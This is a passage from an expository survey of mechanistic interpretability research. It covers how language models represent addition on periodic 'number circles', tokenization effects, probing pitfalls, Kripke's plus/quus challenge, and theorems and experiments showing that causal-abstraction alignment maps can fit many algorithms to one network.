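|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Every even number |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, 34 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14, 34 |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14 |

As in the network that adds modulo 113, one circle would be enough in principle, but the others make neighbouring answers easier to tell apart. The numbers 14 and 15 are about 7 degrees apart on the largest circle and on opposite sides of the smallest. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, Llama assigned more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

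These circles can't be a relabeled month circle, because a month circle returns to its starting point after twelve months, while the circle of size 5 ends up two places past its starting point.

The team traced the addition to 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in layer 18. Switching them off lowered accuracy from 95% to 24% on sums and from 81% to 37% on month questions with offsets up to twelve. When the team instead switched off all the other neurons in that feed-forward step, accuracy was still 86% on sums and 78% on the month questions.

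They also set the positions on the circles directly. For the question "What month is four months after March?", the sum is 7, so setting the positions to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over many prompts, such changes worked, but they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, and the method largely failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". So Llama uses these circles, but they probably aren't the only thing in layer 18 that affects the answer.

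### Which number stands for Monday

Llama's numbering of months is the obvious one, with January as 1. Its numbering of weekdays was less consistent. When Feucht and colleagues copied sums from weekday questions into addition prompts, the results were 4 higher than they expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. But when they moved the circles directly, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. They call this "messy" and don't claim to understand it.

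The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the next Monday is 12. For weekdays the team moved only the circles of sizes 2, 5 and 10. On all three, 10 has the same position as 0.

The experiment could give evidence against the label "Monday is 1", which is unusual for a label. Nothing inside the network that adds modulo 113 could show which token stands for 1. But Llama uses the same neurons for weekdays and for sums, and ordinary text fixes the meaning of the number tokens it uses to write sums. Copying a weekday's sum into an addition prompt therefore shows which number Llama treats that sum as.

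### Numbers in chunks

The experiment also depended on how Llama tokenizes numbers. Llama has a single token for 14, so it can output a copied sum in one step. A model that writes one digit at a time would have to produce "1" first, so the experimenters would need a different test.

Early versions of Llama had one token per digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer versions and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

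Longer numbers create another problem, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) examines in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models' tokenizer split long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, unless commas in the number made it split from the right.

| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
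| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |
| GPT-3.5 accuracy | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 accuracy | 84.4% | 98.9% |

The accuracies are for sums of numbers with seven to nine digits. Without commas, the groups in this example don't line up because the sum has one more digit, so 830 counts tens of thousands but 118 counts hundreds of thousands. When the sum had more digits than both numbers, GPT-3.5 got 8.25% right without commas. Nearly all its errors had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. When the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers, commas made little difference.

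Other separators worked about as well as commas, and extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged did not help. The model also did better when it first rewrote the problem with commas. So whether GPT-3.5 could add seven-digit numbers depended partly on how someone typed them. These models are now old, but any tokenizer that groups digits from the left has the same digit-alignment problem.

Later work varied the input and output tokens separately. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers, using either one token per digit or one per number for the input and, independently, for the output. They wrote the digits in reverse, units first, so that a model could work out each digit of the sum without knowing the later ones. They used linear probes to test which digits of the sum were present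 at the equals sign, before the model had written anything.

| Input tokens | Output tokens | Accuracy of the five best versions | Digits found at the equals sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | Units |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | Units |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | All three, units least clearly |

The probe results depend on the output tokens. A model that writes 578 as one token has to determine all three digits at once, whereas a model that writes one digit at a time can leave the remaining digits for later steps. Baeumel and colleagues say that performance also depends on the output tokens. Their training curves fit this claim, but the results for the best version of each model do not, because only the model that uses whole-number tokens for both input and output does clearly worse than the others.

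When the models wrote the digits in the usual order, they began with the hundreds digit, which depends on whether the tens carry. The probes then found the tens digit in advance 29% of the time for models with digits on both sides and 69% for those that read whole numbers, compared with about 10% by chance. So these models looked ahead when the task required it, although training rewarded only predicting the next digit.

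*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) had already argued that models with single-digit and multi-digit tokens learn different arithmetic tasks. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 reported how the models split numbers into tokens, and 83 compared models of both types without noting the difference.

How a network splits numbers into tokens may determine whether it forms number circles. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models that learned to add six-digit numbers developed the patterns for 2, 5 and 10 if they split the numbers into groups of three digits, but not if they had one token for most numbers. Other models that can add may therefore not do it the way Llama does.

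### Quantities that probes find and the answer doesn't use

Feucht and colleagues recovered a circle of months from Llama's activations at the month's own token. At the last token, where the addition takes place, no circle appeared until layers 22 to 25. If they had stopped after finding the first circle, they might have concluded that Llama adds by rotating through the months.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a clearer case of this kind. They trained transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a position D, counted from 0 on the right, and the answer is

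⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Take the digit at position 2 of 500 in base 7. The power 7² is 49, and 500 divided by 49 is about 10.2, which rounds down to 10. Dividing 10 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3. This is right, because 500 in base 7 is 1313.

A network might work in the same stages as the formula. Three ten-layer networks, with layers numbered 0 to 9, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases held out from training. Linear probes found every quantity in the formula. The scores below are R², the share of the variation that a probe explains, with a maximum of 1. For comparison, the last column shows how well a linear formula can predict each quantity from N, B and D alone.

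| Quantity | In the example | Where the probe did best | Probe | From N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | 49 | Position of D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / Bᴰ | 10.2 | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| N / Bᴰ, rounded down | 10 | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 3 | Output, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities appear in roughly the right order. One warning sign was that probes could recover much of this information from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as from trained ones.

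Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions receive from the position of D. While a network answered one question, they replaced everything the output positions read there with activations from another question. If the other question has 600 instead of 500, its quotient is 12.2, which rounds down to 12 and leaves a remainder of 5. The answer should therefore change from 3 to 5 if the output relies on the quotient from that position.

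| The other question differs only in | Answer stays the same | Answer changes to that of the other question |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The answer changed only when D did. So this route carries information to the output positions about which digit the question asks for, and they don't use the quotient that the probes found there. A search for the most important connections supported this. The networks it produced kept about a fifth of the possible connections and were still 93.4% accurate, and in them information about N, B and D mostly reached the output by separate routes.

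A decoder can recover a quantity that the network does not use. Here, the quotient is present at the position of D, but the answer doesn't depend on reading it from there. Darade and Thorat don't claim that the network never divides. The output positions receive N, B and D and might recalculate the quotient, but nobody has yet worked out what happens there.

### Plus and quus

Even a perfect test record doesn't determine which function a system computes. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply it to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*.

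Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. But all the earlier answers also fit another function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If the person had meant quus by "plus" all along, the answer should have been 5. A sceptic asks what fact about the person's past use shows that they meant addition.

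In both readings, "68" stands for 68 and "125" for 125, and we choose the answer from the scores by the same rule, so this is not another case of relabelling. The two functions agree on every sum in the record and differ only on sums outside it. Fixing every label therefore doesn't help us choose between them, because we can know how to read an answer without knowing what the answers to untested sums will be.

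We can test every input in a small domain. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama all 10,000 pairs of numbers up to 100, including 68 and 57, so a sceptic would have to move the limit from 57 to 101. A longer test would force the sceptic to move the limit again, but no finite test can eliminate it.

One reply is that a speaker has a disposition to answer 125, even if nobody has asked yet. A network's dispositions are very definite, because its weights fix its scores for every input it can take. But these dispositions don't single out addition. Llama gets 2.8% of the tested sums wrong, so its dispositions match neither plus nor quus. Calling those answers mistakes already assumes that it should be adding.

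Another reply is to assume that the function has some regularity. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, prove that this can work for certain functions on lists. Suppose that changing the items of a list or removing some of them gives the same result whether we do it before or after applying the function. If the function turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], it must reverse every list, so one example settles infinitely many cases. But as Lewis and colleagues acknowledge, a sceptic can ask why we should assume the regularity.

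Functions that match addition only up to a point occur in practice as well as in philosophy. Barman and colleagues trained small language models to add numbers of limited length, then tested them on longer numbers.

| Model and longest training numbers | Extra help | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B, 15 digits | None | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
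| Llama-3.2 1B, 15 digits | Number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 20 digits | None | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 20 digits | Markers for digit columns | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

With the number features, a probe could read the last digit of the sum from Llama's activations 85% of the time, up from 13% without them. Llama's accuracy still collapsed on much longer numbers, so better internal information about the sum was not enough for it to add such numbers reliably. The column markers helped more, although they contain no rule for carrying.

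These collapses show that a high score on short numbers is poor evidence about long ones. Barman and colleagues present them as support for Kripke's challenge, but a sceptic could raise that challenge just as well about a model that never failed.

Correct sums also don't show which procedure produced them. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B an explicit procedure for adding digit by digit and told it to write down every step. With five-digit numbers, it got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those came with correct steps. For 55900 + 40560, its written steps lead to 100000, but it gave the correct answer, 96460.

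Knowing the mechanism gives us evidence about untested sums. A network that computed quus would need some part that responds differently once a number reaches 57, and researchers can look for such a part. They can also work out where a known mechanism will depart from addition. All of Llama's circles for month questions return to their starting positions after 100 steps, so 14 and 114 have the same positions on them. These circles therefore add modulo 100, which gives the same results as ordinary addition for sums up to 36. This would explain why a copied 14 sometimes came out as 114. But Llama gets most sums above 100 right, so something else must keep track of the hundreds. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with longer periods.

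A mechanism could thus show that a network will answer 5 to 68 + 57, but not that 5 is a mistake. According to Barman and colleagues, Kripke's own answer was that a way of extending a rule is correct if it survives a community's practice of correcting its members. For a network, that standard comes from the people who use it to add.

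## Small logic networks that fit many algorithms

A network's mechanism can help us predict its answers only if we can tell which mechanism it has. Even in networks with about a dozen neurons, several candidate mechanisms often pass the usual tests.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no if only one pair matches. For example, the answer is yes for two circles and two stars, and also for a circle with a star and a square with a triangle. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, while pigeons have not shown that they can.

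The network has four inputs, two layers of four neurons and one output, and each neuron replaces a negative total with zero. With inputs x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1, the first layer computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁) and the same two expressions for x₃ and x₄. The first two add up to d₁, which is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches. The other two add up to d₂, which does the same for the second pair. The second layer computes max(0, d₁ − d₂), max(0, d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂, and the output is

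max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂)).

| First pair | Second pair | Output | If at most 0 means yes | If at most 0.5 means yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Same | Different | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Different | Same | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Different | Different | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Geiger and colleagues use the first rule, and with it the network does the task perfectly. With a threshold of 0.5, the same network answers yes to everything. (Their published weights have +0.99 where this formula has −0.99. With a plus sign, two differing pairs would give 1.98 and count as a no, so the minus sign is presumably what they intended.)

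The small gap of 0.01 is useful if the inputs can be any numbers. When both pairs differ, the network still outputs yes unless one difference is more than 199 times the other. With −0.5 in place of −0.99, the gap would be 0.5, but the network would fail once one difference was more than three times the other.

For inputs of 0 and 1, the task is also a parity task, because the answer is yes exactly when the number of 1s is even. An algorithm that compared x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ would therefore give the same answers as one that compared x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. We have to examine the network's internals to find out which comparisons it makes.

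### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first pair matches, and B₂ records whether the second does. The output is yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal. We take the first two neurons to represent B₁ and read equal activations as "match".

Under causal abstraction, the algorithm has to predict what the network does after interventions as well as on ordinary inputs. Suppose the network runs on 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second differs, so the answer is no. We then replace the activations of the first two neurons with those from a run on 1, 0, 0, 0, where the first pair differs. The algorithm predicts yes, since both pairs now count as different. In the network, d₁ and d₂ are both 1 and the output is 0, so the answer is yes, as predicted.

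If these neurons instead held the rival algorithm's comparison of x₁ with x₃, the swap would change nothing and the answer would still be no, because x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0 on both inputs. This single swap therefore rules out that reading of the two neurons, although the two algorithms agree on every ordinary input.

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network's decoded answer matches the algorithm's prediction. It therefore depends on the decoding rule. With the threshold of 0.5, our network's output would decode to yes after every swap, so its accuracy would be about 50% if the algorithm's predictions were split evenly between yes and no.

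A perfect score covers only the states that the swaps can reach. If we set both of the first two neurons to 1, our rule decodes this state as "match" because the activations are equal, but the rest of the network responds as if the pair differed. No input produces that state, so no interchange intervention will reveal the error.

Variables seldom have their own neurons in trained networks, so researchers use an invertible alignment map to express a layer's activations in new coordinates. They convert the activations from both runs, swap the coordinates that represent the variable, convert the result back and let the network continue. When Geiger and others trained a network on the same-or-different task, they found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm, but rotating the activations made the algorithm fit.

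With a more elaborate re-description, one can find the algorithm even in a circuit that doesn't seem to use it. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂ and doesn't use D₁.

| First pair | Second pair | D₁ | D₂ | Are D₁ and D₂ equal? |
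|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Same | Different | 1 | 0 | No |
| Different | Same | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Different | Different | 0 | 1 | No |

The last column shows whether the second pair matches, which is B₂. We can therefore re-describe D₁ and D₂ as B₁ and B₂ without losing information, and the circuit then counts as comparing two comparisons. However, to intervene on B₁ and set it to "different", we have to fix D₁ at 0 and also rewrite the rule for D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair and gives the opposite of its usual result. Whether the circuit implements the algorithm depends on whether we count this operation as setting a variable.

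### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

Several algorithms can also fit the same network without elaborate re-description. For example, a network can compute XOR with two hidden neurons, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its output is h₁ − 2h₂, and we count anything above 0.5 as true.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
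| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The usual reading treats h₁ as OR and h₂ as AND, so the network computes "OR but not AND". We could also count only the middle value of h₁ as true, so that h₁ is already the XOR and the output copies it. Both readings fit the truth table. But if we run the network on 0, 1 and replace h₁ with its value from 1, 1, the output is 2, which counts as true. The first reading predicts this. The second predicts false, because it counts that value of h₁ as false.

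A third reading is also consistent with every swap. In this reading, h₁ is the sum of two bits and h₂ is the carried 1, so the output is the sum minus twice the carry, which is the units digit in binary. The logical and arithmetical readings hardly conflict, though, because one describes the activations in more detail than the other.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for conflicts between explanations that a difference in detail can't account for. They considered only explanations made of logic gates and did not count swapping 0 and 1 as a new explanation. Their main example was a network trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which was small enough to search thoroughly.

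They first looked for circuits by removing neurons and connections in every combination and testing whether the remaining network still computed XOR. Of these circuits, 85 made no errors. They then worked through each one layer by layer and listed the gates that each neuron could be, given how they had read the neurons before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete readings each, for a total of 45,543.

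They also searched from the algorithm to the network. There are 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT within the depth they allowed. They took two of these and tried to match their intermediate gates to every possible group of neurons. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 different matches that had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

The 159 matches are more worrying than the 45,543 readings because they passed every swap. The readings only had to be consistent with the activations on ordinary inputs, and the XOR reading of h₁ shows that such a reading can fail after a single swap. But XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so the swaps can't be very varied, and a network with six hidden neurons has room to compute the same thing several times.

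The team trained networks with two hidden layers on various logic gates, and the problem got worse as the number of neurons in each hidden layer increased.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median number of circuit readings | Median number of algorithm matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these counts, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

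Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also question whether we should reject a quite different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

### Why any algorithm for the task can fit

With unrestricted alignment maps, Sutter and colleagues proved, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, given five assumptions:

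1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list. Texts and digital images satisfy this.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make it the top-scoring one, without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
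5. The network solves the task under the highest-score rule.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models because some tokens may be unable to get the top score, though this seems rare.

XOR illustrates the proof for an algorithm with one intermediate variable, V. At some layer, the four inputs produce four different sets of activations. The alignment map re-expresses these activations in new coordinates, each of which identifies the input on its own. The coordinate assigned to V therefore determines V's value, whatever function of the input V is.

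Swapping that coordinate between two runs can produce 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. Four of them occur on ordinary inputs, where the network already gives the right answer. No input produces the other 12, so we can choose which activations the map converts them back into. For each one, we work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap and choose unused activations from which the network gives that answer, so every swap comes out as predicted. The same method works with infinitely many inputs, because there are countably many combinations and uncountably many available activations. The full proof repeats this layer by layer.

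The map therefore already contains the algorithm's answers after every swap. It resembles the decoder from the first section, which did the adding for a network that only returned its input, but here the extra computation happens between two layers. Given fixed rules for the inputs and outputs, there is still a fact about which function the network computes, so an XOR network can't fit an algorithm for AND. But under the theorem, there is no fact about which XOR algorithm it uses.

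### Perfect fits on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing power. The simplest used the neurons as they were, the next kind rotated the activations, and the most powerful were reversible neural networks.

In a harder version of the same-or-different task, each object is a list of four numbers. A network with three layers of 16 neurons was over 99% accurate on this task. One candidate algorithm starts by comparing the objects in each pair. When the maps between the network and this algorithm were rotations, the algorithm fitted much worse at the third layer than at earlier layers, which suggests that the network made the comparisons in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted almost perfectly at every layer, so the fit no longer indicated where the comparisons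 were made.

The non-linear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, although the theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task. Guessing yes or no would be right about 50% of the time, so most of the accuracy above that must come from training the map.

One algorithm did not fit, although the theorem implies that it should. It copies the first object into an intermediate variable and does everything else in one step. All the maps scored about 50% on it. A non-linear map could reach over 99% when fitted to only 1,000 training examples, but no more than 55% with 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was probably too small for the complicated function in the proof.

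They then turned to the indirect-object task in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, counting only the two names as possible answers. The algorithm's variable recorded whether the second half of the sentence mentions the names in the same order as the first. Non-linear maps fitted this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The maps also fitted it, less well, to the two smallest models after training, even though these models never learn the task. The largest model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a powerful map fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start.

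These tests used new sentences but reused names from the map's training data. When the team trained and tested the map on different names, it failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, a non-linear map still fitted perfectly and a linear one fitted fairly well. The map for the untrained model had apparently memorised facts about particular names.

### Rocks, walls and separate parts

The theorem revives the problem of triviality, which Hilary Putnam raised in 1988 and John Searle in 1992. A rock passes through a series of physical states, so we can label its first state as the first step of any program, its second as the second step, and so on. If such labeling were enough to make something run a program, the rock would run every program.

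In 1996 David Chalmers answered that a computation has more structure than a sequence of steps. In his account, each state has several components, each component needs its own part of the physical system, and the parts have to affect one another as the components do. For the same-or-different task, B₁ and B₂ need separate parts, and changing one has to change the answer as the task requires. Labelling the successive states of a rock doesn't supply separate parts that affect one another in this way.

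The maps in the theorem provide both, since each variable has its own coordinate and changing that coordinate always has the predicted effect. Chalmers's condition constrains what the parts do, but an unrestricted map can define the parts so that they meet it. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as essentially an even stronger triviality argument. It is weaker in one respect, because it covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network, whereas a labelled rock could run any program.

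They are nevertheless inclined to accept that the network implements every one of these algorithms. A map that passes all the tests lets an experimenter control the network in the algorithm's terms, setting one variable without changing the others. They argue that we may still lack a good explanation. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar position, that several explanations can be acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network well. They compare this with classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different things but make the same predictions.

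This view is consistent, but it gives up much of what people want to know when they ask how a network does something. If "it compares the pairs first" is true of every large enough network that solves the task, that description can't explain why one of these networks fails on a new kind of object and another doesn't.

### Linear maps and parasite features

Most researchers restrict alignment maps to linear ones, usually rotations. A linear map can do much less of the algorithm's computation itself, and later parts of a network can easily use linearly stored information. When they wrote, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly and uses. Smaller networks do have such variables. For example, some recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction,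 which a linear map would miss.

The best evidence for the restriction comes from networks whose algorithm was known because Sutter and colleagues had trained them to use it. The task was to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where each letter stands for whether a pair of objects matches. One algorithm computes the two "ands" first, and the other computes the equivalent "q and (p or r)".

| Algorithm the network learned | Linear map, that algorithm | Linear map, the other algorithm | Non-linear map |
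|---|---|---|---|
| Two "ands", then "or" | About 100% | About 75% | Almost no difference between the two |
| "Or", then "and" | About 100% | About 65% | 100% for both |

Linear maps, unlike non-linear ones, could identify the right algorithm in both networks. In the largest Pythia model, the fit of linear maps also improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to conclude that the model's representations are linear, but say they can't turn this intuition into a proper argument. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even these maps may partly learn the task themselves.

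A year later, an overlapping team showed in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) that linear maps can find variables that the network doesn't use. They begin with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They then imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no connections to anything later, so the model behaves exactly as before.

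Suppose this neuron, g, is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". Another activation, n, makes the verb plural when it is positive. It is −1 here because both subjects are singular. We rotate these two activations by 45 degrees, which gives the coordinates g + n and g − n, up to a constant factor. We then swap only g + n.

| | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 | Singular |
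| "The woman" | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | Singular |
| "The man", with g + n from "the woman" | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | Plural |

Converting the swapped coordinates back changes n from −1 to 2, so the verb becomes plural. The swap in the other direction makes n equal to −4, and the verb stays singular. The coordinate joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output, and only the rotation connects the two. This makes it look as if the model had a variable that gives women plural verbs. Such a variable is called a *parasite feature*.

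They prove when an invertible linear map can always do this. The map multiplies a difference in the separating direction by some factor k and adds the result to the steering direction. If the two groups of inputs are at least 2δ apart, swapping between groups has to push even the most extreme activation, at distance m from the centre, past the steering threshold t. This requires k > (m + t)/2δ. But swapping within a group must not change the answer. If the members of a group differ by at most w, and every activation is at least e away from the threshold, this requires k < e/w. A suitable k exists whenever

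e/w > (m + t)/2δ.

For example, if δ = 1, m = 1.5, t = 0.5, e = 0.3 and w = 0.1, any k between 1 and 3 satisfies the condition. The condition is easier to meet when groups are tight and well separated, which is common in trained networks. There is also a proven version for rotations, with stricter conditions.

In the experiments, each map was a rotation followed by an unrestricted linear change to two coordinates. In Pythia 1B, such a map made a subject's gender control whether the model preferred singular or plural verbs. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

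That result would mislead nobody, because no one thinks English works that way. The second case is more realistic. As described earlier, Mueller and colleagues looked in Llama-3.1 8B for the carried 1 of two-digit addition, and rotations failed to find it. The slightly freer maps succeeded. For example, swapping the supposed carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should lower the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps worked well at layer 20.

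However, removing the two coordinates from the model only lowered its accuracy on sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random ones left it at about 99.1%. Since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits produce a carry, losing the model's only record of the carry should have lowered accuracy far more. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this isn't conclusive. In addition, a real carry should only ever change the answer by 10, but the team could train maps that used the same separation of the inputs to change it by other amounts.

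They suggest plotting the two coordinates to check for parasites. For real agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural subjects lie in the regions where the model writes singular and plural verbs. For the two parasites, all the ordinary inputs lie in a region where the output doesn't change, and the groups differ along one diagonal while the output changes along the other. The plot is useful, but the definition of a parasite still requires the two directions to be causally independent in the network. The team admits that causal independence is hard to define exactly and offers only conditions that should usually be sufficient. Restricting maps to linear ones therefore removes the worst of the triviality, but a high score is still not enough.

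### New inputs and tests of every step

Geiger and colleagues would judge an explanation by how well it extends to new cases. Suppose a child can do the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares the pairs first, the child should also succeed with arrows pointing up or down, once able to tell the arrows apart. We could predict nothing about arrows from a mapping tailored to the original shapes and faces. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would do on variants of a task, such as the same question about prices in a different currency.

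The experiment with unseen names supports this, since the map for the untrained model failed on new names while the maps for the trained model passed. But new inputs are not enough if they are of the same kind as the old ones. In the "(p and q) or (q and r)" experiment, Sutter and colleagues also scored the maps on inputs not used to train them, and the wrong algorithm still passed with non-linear maps.

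How different the new inputs should be is a matter of judgement. In a demanding test by Feucht and colleagues, a map trained only on questions about months produced the right numbers in addition prompts. A parasite feature would probably fail that test, because the map was not trained to steer the model towards numbers.

Another reply is to test every step of an explanation, as Palumbo and colleagues' axioms for a valid interpretation require. One that reaches the right answer through wrong intermediate values would then fail.

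This would probably catch many of the readings that Méloux and colleagues counted. It seems less effective against the maps in the theorem, because a coordinate that identifies the whole input can supply the correct value of every variable at every step. Palumbo and colleagues' requirement of explicit translation rules is more useful here. If a rule is a long list with an entry for every input, readers can see that the translation does most of the computation.

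### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Even if a network has many acceptable explanations, we may be able to tell whether two networks work the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) calls two interpretations equivalent if exactly the same networks implement them. Two interpretations that differ only in their names for 0 and 1 then count as the same interpretation.

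The test compares two networks by producing variants of each, changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. It then checks how often a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If the two networks work in the same way, this should happen about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

They tried it on transformers that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for this, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect-object task, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, in line with earlier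 studies that found different circuits in them.

The test requires no labels for the activations, but it does require knowing which parts are unimportant. It measures resemblance by how well a linear map turns one network's activations into the other's. Some such restriction on the map is unavoidable. If we allowed every alignment map, the theorem would imply that any two algorithms for a task fit all the same networks, provided the networks were large enough and met the other assumptions. All algorithms for the task, including sorting and counting, would then be equivalent by Sun and Toneva's principle.

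Research on recovering hidden causes from data offers another requirement weaker than a unique explanation. A method achieves *block identifiability* if it finds a group of variables that carries all the information in the true group and nothing else. The values within the group may still be relabeled or rescaled. This requirement would rule out the maps in the theorem, whose coordinates each carry the entire input. But it would also reject the natural reading of the hand-built network, because the first two neurons record which of x₁ and x₂ is larger as well as whether they match. To accept that reading, we would have to let a group carry extra information as long as the later layers don't use it, and checking this again requires interventions.
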